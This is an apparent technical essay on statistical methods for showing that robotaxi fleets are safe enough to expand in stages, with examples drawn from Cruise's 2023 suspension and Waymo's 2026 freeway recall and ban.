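If the total tolerance is 10 percent and there are five equal stages, each stage's tolerance is 2.1 percent. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate how much of the budget is left, then finds the largest group of users that keeps the risk of overspending within that stage's tolerance. If no group is small enough, nobody else gets the update. The company can hold back part of the budget for later stages, which is useful if it expects to modify the update.

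A release under this scheme can continue after some bad results, whereas the bootstrapping argument fails after a single mishap. A robotaxi company could try something similar by allowing a set number of crashes beyond what human drivers would have. That would be harder, partly because the basic calculation of Li and colleagues works best when many individual outcomes average out, and a handful of deaths is too few for that. Software companies also usually pick the users for each stage at random, so the first group resembles the next, while robotaxi companies choose where to start and may leave the harder roads for later.

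### Where the method stops working

A fault-free system is implausible for ordinary cars in traffic, so Bishop and colleagues instead consider a system whose mishap rate is at most ε, a very low number. The worst case for such a system is again a rate of exactly ε, so the predicted chance of driving the next F miles without a mishap cannot exceed e^(−εF), however many mishap-free miles have already been driven.

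This limits the horizon. With the rate of 10⁻⁸ per kilometer and a 90 percent target, the limit is 6.5 million miles. The company with 50 cars would take two and a half years to drive that far, but Waymo does it in less than two weeks. If the assessor can instead defend a rate one hundredth of the human death rate, the limit for a 95 percent target is about 470 million miles, or roughly two years of Waymo's driving.

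The limit on total risk also weakens. The chance of no mishap over M miles is now at least P × e^(−εM). With 90 percent confidence that the death rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate, the total risk is at most 11 percent over 100 million miles and 19 percent over a billion, and this limit keeps rising toward 100 percent as the miles increase.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction becomes too pessimistic to be credible. If an assessor begins with a bound of one mishap per 1,000 trips, the method still predicts one per 1,000 after a billion mishap-free trips. They propose that the assessor keep gathering other evidence, such as simulation and verification, to lower ε or raise P while the fleet is driving. How far this would work in practice remains an open question. Strigini and Povyakalo, like Zhao and colleagues, would also use the records of similar earlier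 products, but they concede that the necessary data are not widely available and that companies with good internal records are most likely to benefit.

Even an acceptably safe fleet eventually has a mishap. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 10 percent chance of killing someone within about 10 million miles, and a 50 percent chance within 64 million. A single mishap caused by the software reduces P to zero and invalidates the whole argument. For cars on public roads, the method therefore suits the first stages, when a mishap would be unexpected.

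The past driving also has to include the same mix of conditions as the future driving. This is difficult in the early stages, because one test car cannot sample every district in which a fleet will operate. A record from the summer does not support a stage in the winter. The rule is therefore easier to defend when a company adds cars on the same streets than when each stage also opens new streets.

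Another weakness of the method, shared by any target for the probability of no mishap, is that it ignores how many people a faulty fleet might kill. Bishop and colleagues accept that some decision makers will care more about the number of accidents than about whether there are any, and say the model would need to be extended to address this.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, later extended the fault-free version of the argument to systems that change, so that driving before a change can still count as evidence after it. They found that this earlier driving can help substantially, especially while the system has driven little since the change.

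### Other models for growing in stages

A simpler approach is to set a fixed failure rate for each stage. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) proposes fewer than one failure per 10 million operating hours for a pilot, and fewer than one per 100 million for a paid service. These thresholds are clear, but a pilot fleet could not drive enough to show that it meets them. Demonstrating even the first with 95 percent confidence would require 30 million hours without a failure. That would take fifty cars nearly 300 years if each drove 1,000 miles a week at 25 miles per hour.

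*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) treats testing as a series of decisions. At the start of each quarter, a manufacturer decides how many tests of a set distance to run. It receives a reward when it becomes confident enough, for example 95 percent, that hazardous events are rarer than some reference rate, and it receives a penalty for every hazardous event during testing. The manufacturer represents its belief about the event rate as a gamma distribution, which it updates after each quarter. The method calculates the best decision for the last quarter first and then works backward, so each decision takes the later ones into account.

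The penalty limits how large a stage can be. If the reward is worth 19 events and there has been one event for every ten tests so far, the manufacturer should never run more than 190 tests in a quarter, because beyond that it would expect to cause more harm than success is worth.

In the model, a manufacturer that looks only one quarter ahead should stop once the observed event rate exceeds the reference rate, unless the reward for continuing is worth at least 1,800 events for 95 percent confidence, or about 25,000 for 99 percent. With several quarters left, continuing with a few tests can make sense if the record is still short or the manufacturer has good reason to expect improvement. The manufacturer should test most when the observed rate is low but still very uncertain. This agrees with bootstrapping, in which a short clean record justifies a larger step.

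Outside evidence can increase the amount of testing needed instead of reducing it. Morton and colleagues found that if, for example, a simulation suggests an event rate only 10 percent below the reference, and the manufacturer has moderate trust in it, the manufacturer may need more road tests than if it had ignored the simulation. This is because the manufacturer must now take seriously the possibility that the true rate is slightly too high.

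This model can handle mishaps, which the bootstrapping formula cannot. However, its recommendations depend on how the manufacturer weighs a hazardous event against success, and other people bear much of the harm. A regulator may therefore prefer an explicit limit on the chance of a mishap. Morton and colleagues offer their results as general guidance, not as a testing plan for a particular system, and they leave out the cost of the tests.

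*An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) offers a method for choosing where the cars should drive next, which neither earlier model does. It treats the chance of a risky event as a function of the surroundings, such as traffic, lanes and weather. The method then weighs what the developer would learn from a deployment against its risk, with an adjustable weight for how much the decision makers dislike uncertainty.

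Jang shows how a company could revise its forecast for a new city after the first million miles. Based on crash records in other cities, the model's median forecast for Boston is 1.18 reported crashes per million miles. With no crashes in the first million miles, the forecast would fall to 0.55. With one it would be 0.99, and with three it would rise to 2.19. The same three crashes would roughly triple the forecast for Miami, from 0.68 to 2.13, but not quite double the one for Denver, from 0.98 to 1.76, presumably because the Miami forecast was less certain to begin with. With this method, a crash adjusts the forecast instead of invalidating it, and the method suits events that happen about once per million miles. But it needs a complete prior based on other cities, and a company opening its first driverless service has no such record of its own.

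## When the software or the roads change between stages

Every calculation that turns past miles into confidence about future ones assumes a fixed mishap rate. That rate may change when a company updates the software or sends its cars to a new city, and the earlier miles would then have been driven at a different rate. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes seldom make a system much worse.

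Robotaxi companies cannot meet that condition for long. The 648 Waymo crashes in Jang's insurance study, which occurred between June 2025 and April 2026, involved three combinations of vehicle generation and software version. The roads matter too. Waymo's cars had 2.9 reported crashes of any severity per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. At the Phoenix rate, Waymo would have had 21 crashes over its 7.3 million Austin miles, but it had 74.

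Starting again after every change is not practical either. If Waymo replaced its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That is enough to support a claim about serious injuries, but only a sixteenth of the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

A company can still use its old miles as partial evidence of safety if it argues that the new version, or the new place, is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and colleagues list several grounds for such a claim. The developer may have fixed known faults, added an independent safety monitor or adopted better development methods. The old conditions may also have been harder than the new ones. None of these grounds makes the claim certain, since even a bug fix can introduce a new bug. The assessor therefore gives the claim a probability φ, based on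 how often similar changes have made things worse.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that taking the old software's reliability distribution as the prior for the new software gives optimistic results, even if the new software is certain to be more reliable. For example, the company with 50 cars needed 1.4 million clean miles when its bad case was three times the human rate of serious crashes. If an update improved that bad case to just above the human rate, the cars would be safer, but the company would need 7.1 million clean miles.

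Zhao and colleagues deal with this by using a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to pairs of rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor states only two beliefs: a probability θ that the old version meets a strict goal ε, and the probability φ that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven n miles without a mishap and the new one m miles. The lowest confidence that the new version's rate is within a bound b is very nearly

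c = G / (G + B₁ + B₂)

where

- G = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(n + m)), for the case in which both versions just meet the goal
- B₁ = (1 − θ) × e^(−b(n + m)), for the case in which both are slightly too dangerous
- B₂ = (1 − φ) × e^(−bm), for the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous

If θ and φ add up to 1 or less, the guaranteed confidence is zero. Otherwise, miles driven with the old version reduce B₁ but not B₂, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only miles driven with the new version can reduce B₂.

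The table applies the formula to the 69-million-mile example, in which there is just enough evidence to be 95 percent confident that the old version is no deadlier than human drivers.

| Doubt that the new version is no worse | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 million |
| 1% | 19 million |
| 5% | 72 million |

A 5 percent doubt requires more extra driving than the old version needed to meet the target. Small doubts add so many miles here because the old version only just met the target, which leaves no margin for new doubt. If it had driven 200 million clean miles, a 1 percent doubt would require no extra driving and a 5 percent doubt would require 31 million more miles.

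A very long safe record for the old version eventually lowers confidence in the new one, in the "too good to be true" case that Zhao and colleagues described. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, traced this to the exact meaning of "no worse". If a company replaces one system with another built by a better process, the new one is usually safer, but the old one may have been unusually good, and a spotless record makes that more likely. If the company instead adds an independent monitor to the old system, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would also fail, however good the old one was.

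They call the second case "unconditional improvement". Under this assumption, the guaranteed confidence keeps rising as the old record grows, toward

φe^(−εm) / (φe^(−εm) + (1 − φ)e^(−bm))

This is the formula for a single version, with φ in place of θ. At best, a long record from the old version lets the assessor start the new version with φ as the prior confidence. If φ is 99 percent, the assessor can have 99 percent confidence in the new version before it has driven a mile. If φ is 90 percent, the new version must drive 69 million miles to reach 95 percent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think φ will often be higher than θ, because extra safety channels rarely make a system more dangerous, while machine-learning systems often fail more than their developers would like.

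Many updates are not improvements in this sense. A company may change the software to make rides smoother or trips faster, which gives no reason to expect fewer crashes. Introducing a new vehicle such as Waymo's Ojai is more like replacing one system with another, because its sensors may differ in ways that help in some situations and hurt in others.

Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If a company releases 26 updates in a year and is 99 percent sure that each is harmless, the chance that all 26 are harmless is only 77 percent, assuming the doubts are independent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave open how to combine evidence across many changes when only some are improvements.

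The value of φ has to come from analyzing the change itself. Under *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, developers assess how each update affects safety and then revise the safety case to match. Its case study is a system from the British company Wayve that relies on end-to-end machine learning. This makes the assessment harder because retraining can alter the car's behavior in situations the engineers did not intend to affect.

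### Separate rates for different conditions

A second approach divides the driving by conditions, so that a change in the roads is treated as a change in the share of miles driven in each condition. Popov, who criticised conservative Bayesian inference, objects to any model that treats the vehicle as a black box with one accident rate for every mile, because it gives a mile on an empty motorway the same weight as a mile in a crowded city at night. In Popov's "white-box" model, the overall rate is a weighted sum like the one for scenario tests, with each condition's accident rate multiplied by its share of the miles. The assessor is unsure of both the shares and the rates, and updates the shares using the number of miles driven in each condition and the rates using the accidents in each condition.

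Popov illustrates this with an invented fleet of five cars that drive 500 miles in total without an accident.

| Condition | Expected share before | Expected share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

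The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the overall expected rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles because the cars met the most dangerous condition far more often than the assessor had expected. A black-box model would have lowered its estimate after 500 accident-free miles, regardless of the mix of conditions.

The rise in the expected rate is justified only if the 500 miles are a fair sample of future driving. Popov's prior for the shares carries no more weight than 100 miles of driving, so the 500 new miles easily outweigh it. If engineers had chosen difficult roads on purpose, they should have kept the old shares, which would have lowered the expected rate to 1.95. The company therefore has to record why its cars drove where they did.

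*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) extends the model to data sharing. Each car estimates its mix of conditions from its own driving, but takes the accident rate in each condition from the whole fleet. In the example above, the first car drove only seven miles in condition 1. Those miles alone would lower its estimate for that condition only from 6.6 to 6.5 accidents per 1,000 miles, while the fleet's 127 miles lower it to 4.7.

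Sharing also reveals which cars have the highest risk. At the fleet's rates, the first car, which drove mostly in easy conditions, has an expected 1.9 accidents per 1,000 miles. The third car, which runs the same software but spent nearly half its miles in condition 1, has an expected 2.6. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could then recall or warn only the cars whose driving conditions invalidate the safety claim. This would be most useful for cars that people own, because a robotaxi company already decides where its cars go and could send them elsewhere.

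Popov demonstrated the method only on invented data, because the accident databases he examined from the US, Britain and Germany were not detailed enough. A company could collect sufficiently detailed data itself. Salako and Muhammad describe logging every decision of a safety monitor with its software version and the driving conditions, so that an assessor can select, for example, dry daytime driving at urban intersections with version 5.2. They cite a US trial of connected cars that recorded data ten times a second alongside video, which analysts later labeled with details such as lighting and weather. But a company that sorts its record by version, weather, road and speed may find that hardly any category has enough miles to support a claim.

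### Summer miles and winter claims

Suppose a company drives 1 million miles in summer without an injury crash. By the classical calculation, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that its cars have at most 3 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's data. It now wants to make the same claim for winter.

| Condition | Summer miles driven | Share of summer driving | Share of winter driving |
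|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 700,000 | 70% | 35% |
| Dry, night | 200,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Wet, day | 80,000 | 8% | 18% |
| Wet, night | 20,000 | 2% | 17% |

The summer record doesn't rule out that all the danger lies in wet nights. It includes only 20,000 clean miles on wet nights, so the rate there could be as high as 150 per million miles. Wet nights make up 17 percent of winter driving, so the overall winter rate could be as high as 25.5 per million miles. The winter claim is therefore 8.5 times weaker than the summer one.

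The company could drive another 100,000 miles on dry nights, 100,000 on wet days and 150,000 on wet nights instead of repeating the whole million. It would then have at least as many miles in each condition as a million miles of winter driving would contain, and if all its miles were clean, it could claim 3 per million for winter as well. This assumes that a wet night is equally dangerous in both seasons, which may not hold if the road freezes. Snow does not appear in the table, and summer driving provides no evidence about it.

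Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose measuring such mismatches. One of their measures adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total:

D = ½ × (|π₁ − ψ₁| + |π₂ − ψ₂| + … + |πₖ − ψₖ|)

where πᵢ is the share of tests in condition i and ψᵢ is its share of real driving. The result runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It also equals the largest possible difference in how often the two mixes produce any chosen set of conditions. For summer and winter in the table, it is 0.35, which is the difference in dry daytime driving. Nobody knows the real mix exactly, so their method starts from a range of priors and reports a range for D. A wide range tells the company to collect more data about the roads before relying on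 the comparison.

The measure can flag a poor sample, but it does not show how much the mismatch weakens a safety claim. It is 0.35 in both directions, even though the amount of weakening depends heavily on direction. A million clean miles with the winter mix would support a summer claim of 6 per million, which is only twice as weak as the winter claim.

The joint prior can therefore use testing in a harder season to support the safety case for an easier one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Adverse situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure can replace about 120 summer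 ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

The 90 percent is still a judgment because their method does not yet derive it from the 14 and 9 percent. The argument is also of little use in the other direction. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars meet their goal in summer but sees at most a 10 percent chance that winter is no more dangerous, the formula from Zhao and colleagues guarantees nothing about winter, however many miles the cars have driven in summer.

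A single test car has a similar problem across a region. If it makes 20 trips a day, it completes 300 in about two weeks. If those trips were drawn at random from a whole year and the whole region, they would have a 95 percent chance of including a condition that affects one trip in 100. But they all come from the same two weeks and perhaps the same few districts, so the car could easily miss that condition. Sharing data does not help while there is only one car, so the company has to spread its trips over seasons, districts and hours, even if this means fewer miles.

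### Giving earlier miles partial weight

Insurers have long had to set prices for drivers and places with little history. Their usual method, called credibility theory, combines a local record with the average of a wider group:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × group average

The weight Z is E / (E + K), where E is the number of miles driven locally. K is larger when rates fluctuate a lot within each place, and smaller when the underlying rates differ between places. Jang calculated these weights for four of Waymo's cities.

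| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of the estimate only after that much driving. After its first million miles in a new city, a company would take 98 percent of the estimate from elsewhere.

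This pull is strong in Phoenix. With 134 crashes, and allowing only for chance, the city's rate is between about 2.4 and 3.4, but the combined estimate is 4.4. Jang based K on how much the rates varied within each city between software versions and quarters. If the rate in Phoenix can shift with the next release, its past rate is a less reliable guide to its future rate than the number of crashes suggests.

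Jang's fuller model also gives more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. It scores similarity using road layout, population and human crash records, and rates San Francisco as the closest match for Boston. The idea is sensible, but four cities are too few to test it. When Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three, using the similarity scores worked no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. A simulation suggested that it would take about twelve cities to detect a benefit. The model's median forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver are also lower than the actual rate in any of the four cities, so they are more useful as an example of how to update a forecast than as predictions of crashes.

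An insurer can accept an estimate that is roughly right on average, because it can raise the price next year, but someone deciding whether to open a stage needs to know how high the rate could be. In Austin, a safety case that relied on the combined estimate of 6.1 would have understated the cars' recorded rate of 10.2.

### A surface-street fleet asks to use freeways

Suppose a fleet has driven 20 million miles on surface streets without a serious-injury crash, and the company wants to take it onto freeways, where human drivers have one such crash per 5 million miles. The assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars' rate on surface streets is at most a tenth of that human rate, and wants 95 percent confidence that they are no worse than human drivers on freeways.

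The table shows how much evidence the surface-street miles provide, calculated from the joint prior. The first column is the assessor's confidence that the cars' rate on freeways is no higher than on surface streets.

| Confidence in "no worse" | Clean freeway miles needed without the surface record | Clean freeway miles needed with it | Freeway miles saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.7 million | 0 | 4.7 million |
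| 95% | 6.7 million | 3.0 million | 3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.7 million | 7.1 million | 1.5 million |
| 80% | 11.7 million | 11.7 million | 0 |

At 90 percent, each surface mile replaces about a thirteenth of a freeway mile. At 80 percent, the 20 million surface miles replace no freeway miles, because the record has become implausibly good. A shorter record of about 7.5 million surface miles would have reduced the freeway miles needed by 0.8 million.

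Even 80 percent confidence would be hard to defend for freeway driving as a whole. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, but a car at 65 miles per hour has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 30. The company can make a better case by assessing how well each group of miles supports claims about particular parts of the driving task.

| Evidence so far | What it supports on freeways | What is missing |
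|---|---|---|
| 17 million miles on slow streets | How often sensors and computers fail; how quickly staff respond | Braking and steering at high speed |
| 3 million miles on fast roads with traffic lights | Following other cars and changing lanes, with partial weight | Merging, ramps and stopping where there is no shoulder |
| Freeway miles with safety drivers | How common each situation is | What the car would have done after each takeover |

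Track tests can supply much of the evidence on braking and steering, and replays in simulation can help with the takeovers. Rare situations need dedicated test driving. If roadworks make up 1 percent of freeway miles, 3 million freeway miles include only 30,000 miles through roadworks. Even if all of those were crash-free, crashes in roadworks alone could still be frequent enough to give the cars five times the human crash rate for freeways as a whole. The company would need 150,000 crash-free miles through roadworks to bring that upper limit down to the human rate.

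In ordinary service, the fleet would have to drive 15 million freeway miles to encounter that many roadworks. The company can reach that number much sooner by deliberately sending cars with safety drivers through roadworks and counting every necessary takeover as a failure. It then has to take the 1 percent share from ordinary traffic, because roadworks would be heavily overrepresented in its test log. The extra testing is worthwhile because Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones several times in 2026.

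## How crashes and near misses change the decision

The calculations so far have mostly assumed no crashes or near misses. Sooner or later a car will have one, and the company and its regulator will have to decide how much to lower their confidence in the fleet's safety and whether to stop the fleet.

### One early mishap

Suppose an assessor considers only two mishap rates possible for a new fleet. The acceptable rate is one mishap per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of deaths in human driving. The bad rate is ten times as high. The assessor is 90 percent sure that the fleet has the acceptable rate, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. The fleet then has a mishap within its first 10 million miles.

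The chance of at least one mishap over that distance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent, at the acceptable rate, and 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent, at the bad rate. This makes at least one mishap about 6.6 times as likely at the bad rate. Dividing the prior odds of 9 to 1 by this ratio gives about 1.35 to 1, so the probability that the fleet has the acceptable rate falls from 90 percent to about 58 percent. The expected mishap rate rises from 1.9 to 4.8 per 100 million miles.

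An assessor who knows exactly when the mishap happened can be more precise. A mishap at any particular mile is ten times as likely at the bad rate, but every clean mile before it favors the acceptable one. After n miles that end in a mishap, the odds are

9 × e^((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸)n) / 10

| Miles driven when the mishap happens | Belief in the acceptable rate just before | Belief just after |
|---|---|---|
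| 1 million | 91% | 50% |
| 5 million | 93% | 59% |
| 10 million | 96% | 69% |
| 26 million | 99% | 90% |
| 50 million | 99.9% | 99% |

In this example, one mishap offsets about 26 million miles driven without one, whether those miles come before or after it. Waymo drives that far in about six weeks, but the company with 50 cars would need almost ten years. A crash that gives a newcomer good reason to stop can therefore be a poor reason for a company with a long record to do the same.

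By contrast, in the fault-free model that Bishop and colleagues use for growing a fleet, one mishap removes all confidence because it disproves the claim that the software has no dangerous fault. The same mishap would only weaken a claim that the software has a low mishap rate. A company that used the fault-free argument to open a stage therefore needs a different argument to continue it.

### How conservative inference treats a few failures

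The 58 percent depends on the assessor's choice of two possible rates. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts only from the 90 percent belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸. If there have been k mishaps in n miles, a rate r makes that record likely in proportion to

r^k × e^(−rn)

The worst prior puts the doubtful 10 percent on the unacceptable rate that makes the record most likely, and the other 90 percent on the acceptable rate that makes it least likely. For a clean record, this acceptable rate is the highest one. After an early mishap it is usually the lowest, because cars that almost never crash would rarely have such a record. The assessor therefore has to decide how low the rate could be.

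The table shows how much this matters when the company has had one mishap in 10 million miles and wants to claim a rate no higher than 10⁻⁷.

| Lowest rate the assessor considers possible | Guaranteed confidence after the mishap | Total miles needed to return to 90%, with no further mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 million miles | 69% | 26 million |
| 1 per billion miles | 19% | 47 million |
| 1 per 10 billion miles | 2% | 69 million |
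| 1 per 10¹⁵ miles | almost 0 | 184 million |

The safer an assessor thinks the cars might be, the more confidence a single mishap takes away. This effect is why Zhao and colleagues required billions of miles of driving after one death.

A company can reduce the loss of confidence after a mishap by arguing for a more realistic minimum failure rate. For software that classifies what it sees, Salako and Muhammad suggest using published tests of similar systems, such as those in which even the best pedestrian detectors have repeatedly made some errors on large standard datasets. Confidence can also recover from a second or third mishap, but each one requires about as many extra miles as the one before.

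### Why a repair is not enough

After a mishap, the company will normally look for the cause and fix it. The mishap is still evidence about how many other faults the cars have, although the company may want to remove it from the record on the grounds that it cannot happen again.

Suppose acceptable cars have one dangerous fault and bad cars have ten, and each fault causes a mishap once per 100 million miles. After the early mishap, the assessor is 58 percent sure that the cars are acceptable. If the company then repairs the fault perfectly, acceptable cars would have no dangerous faults left and bad ones would have nine. The expected rate falls from 4.8 to 3.8 mishaps per 100 million miles, which is still twice what the assessor expected before the mishap.

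The repair would help much more if one common fault had caused nearly all the danger. The company therefore has to investigate whether the fault was an isolated error or came from a weakness that could have caused other faults, such as a gap in its simulations.

Software repaired after a crash is a new version, so miles driven by the old version are only partial evidence of its safety. Salako and Muhammad therefore restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates. A company also cannot count the old version's crash-free miles as evidence while discarding its crash.

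### Logs that omit the type of failure

An assessor revising their confidence after a failure also needs to know what kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) calculate how much this matters for a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Their assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and wants 95 percent confidence in a somewhat weaker limit.

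As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, every assessor in the study needs the same number of correct decisions, whether or not the log would record the type of failure. But suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95 percent confidence, and then one wrong one. An assessor whose log records only that something failed then needs roughly 9 billion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, while one who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion.

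If 4,000 cars each made ten such decisions a second, the first assessor would be satisfied after less than three days of nonstop driving and the second after about eight years. Both use CBI to be cautious, yet the assessor with the poorer log gets the more optimistic answer.

This happens because an acceptable monitor can be much more prone to one type of mistake than the other. It might almost never raise a false alarm, so that nearly all of its few mistakes are missed dangers. A false alarm from such a monitor would be very surprising, so it counts heavily against the belief that the monitor is acceptable. An assessor who counts both types of mistake together cannot take this possibility into account.

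The 10 trillion figure is based on the assumption that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, an acceptable monitor might never make the observed type of mistake. One failure of that type then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of correct operation can restore it.

If a log does not record the type of each failure, an assessor can still be cautious by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two failures could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The lowest confidence may leave the company with no usable claim, so recording the type from the start is better. Salako and Muhammad chose their numbers for illustration and do not convert the number of wrong decisions into a number of crashes. They also assume that the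 log records failure types correctly.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

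In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the California DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The DMV said Cruise had shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the full video, and that Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging.

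Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 cars so they would not pull over after a similar crash. The software fix took weeks, but Cruise never brought its driverless service back to San Francisco. It restarted supervised driving in a few cities, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

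The suspension was justified because the dragging revealed a fault that every Cruise car shared. Any of them could have failed the same way in the same situation, so leaving the fleet on the road would have been dangerous. The crash count alone would not have justified the suspension. Cruise had reported more than 5 million driverless miles, and at the human rate in Waymo's data, human drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance.

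The disclosure problem did more lasting damage because outsiders relied on Cruise for its mileage figures and most of the details of its crashes. An assessor who no longer trusts the company has to reconsider all of that evidence, including the prior, instead of just adding one crash to the record.

### Waymo on freeways

Waymo restricted its own freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, before California's ban in November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the events up to the recall.

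| Date in 2026 | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramps | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves how it handles closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day and decides on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles |
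| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame | The DMV bars driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11, citing both November incidents |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | The same restriction; Waymo also pauses driverless freeway service in its other markets |

The April and May incidents had different causes, so fixing the cause of one did not prevent the other. In April the cars did not recognize the signs closing the ramps. In May the software failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff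 help more when a car entered a construction zone.

Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and returning them to freeways on June 25, according to NHTSA. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* reported that riders in Phoenix could then take freeway trips again, with San Francisco and Los Angeles due to follow within days. The service included areas with construction. Waymo's recall report lists the changes but gives no test results to show how well they worked.

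The record after the repair could not show this either. The 16 listed entries are from only four days, so they were clearly not independent. Three of those days fell in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway rides and the May pause, and one fell in the roughly four months after June 25. If the repair had changed nothing and monthly freeway mileage had stayed about the same, one would expect two such days after it, and the chance of one or none would be about 37 percent.

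The DMV gave particular weight to the recurrence. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the May incidents. The November incidents therefore cast doubt on Waymo's ability to judge when a repair was good enough.

To return to California freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operational design domain, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter reported on November 18, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that the DMV had given no timeline. Waymo's own pause also covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

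### Whether the crash record should have counted for more

According to Waymo's account in MyNewsLA, no collision occurred in the November closure, so the DMV acted on near misses. At the time, Waymo was reporting that its vehicles had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Someone who judges by total harm could argue that the restriction was a mistake. Suppose the cars had driven 10 million freeway miles between their return and November. At the earlier figure of one serious crash per 5 million freeway miles, human drivers would have had about two over that distance. If Waymo's 95 percent reduction also applied on freeways, its cars would have prevented 1.9 of them.

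The construction-zone entries would have to be very dangerous to outweigh that benefit. Fox News reported Waymo's statement that the April and May events also involved no collisions, so none of the 16 known entries led to one. If the entries were independent, we could be 95 percent confident that each has at most a 17 percent chance of causing a collision. Three entries would then cause at most about 0.5 collisions on average, and not every collision would be serious. Barring the cars could make roads more dangerous if their passengers switched to human-driven cars.

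However, Waymo's 95 percent reduction applies only to surface streets. The benefit also depends on mileage, and over 2 million freeway miles the cars would have prevented only about 0.4 serious crashes, less than the upper estimate for the three entries. That estimate is too low if cars that enter together share the same risk, as they probably do when they follow one another into the same closure.

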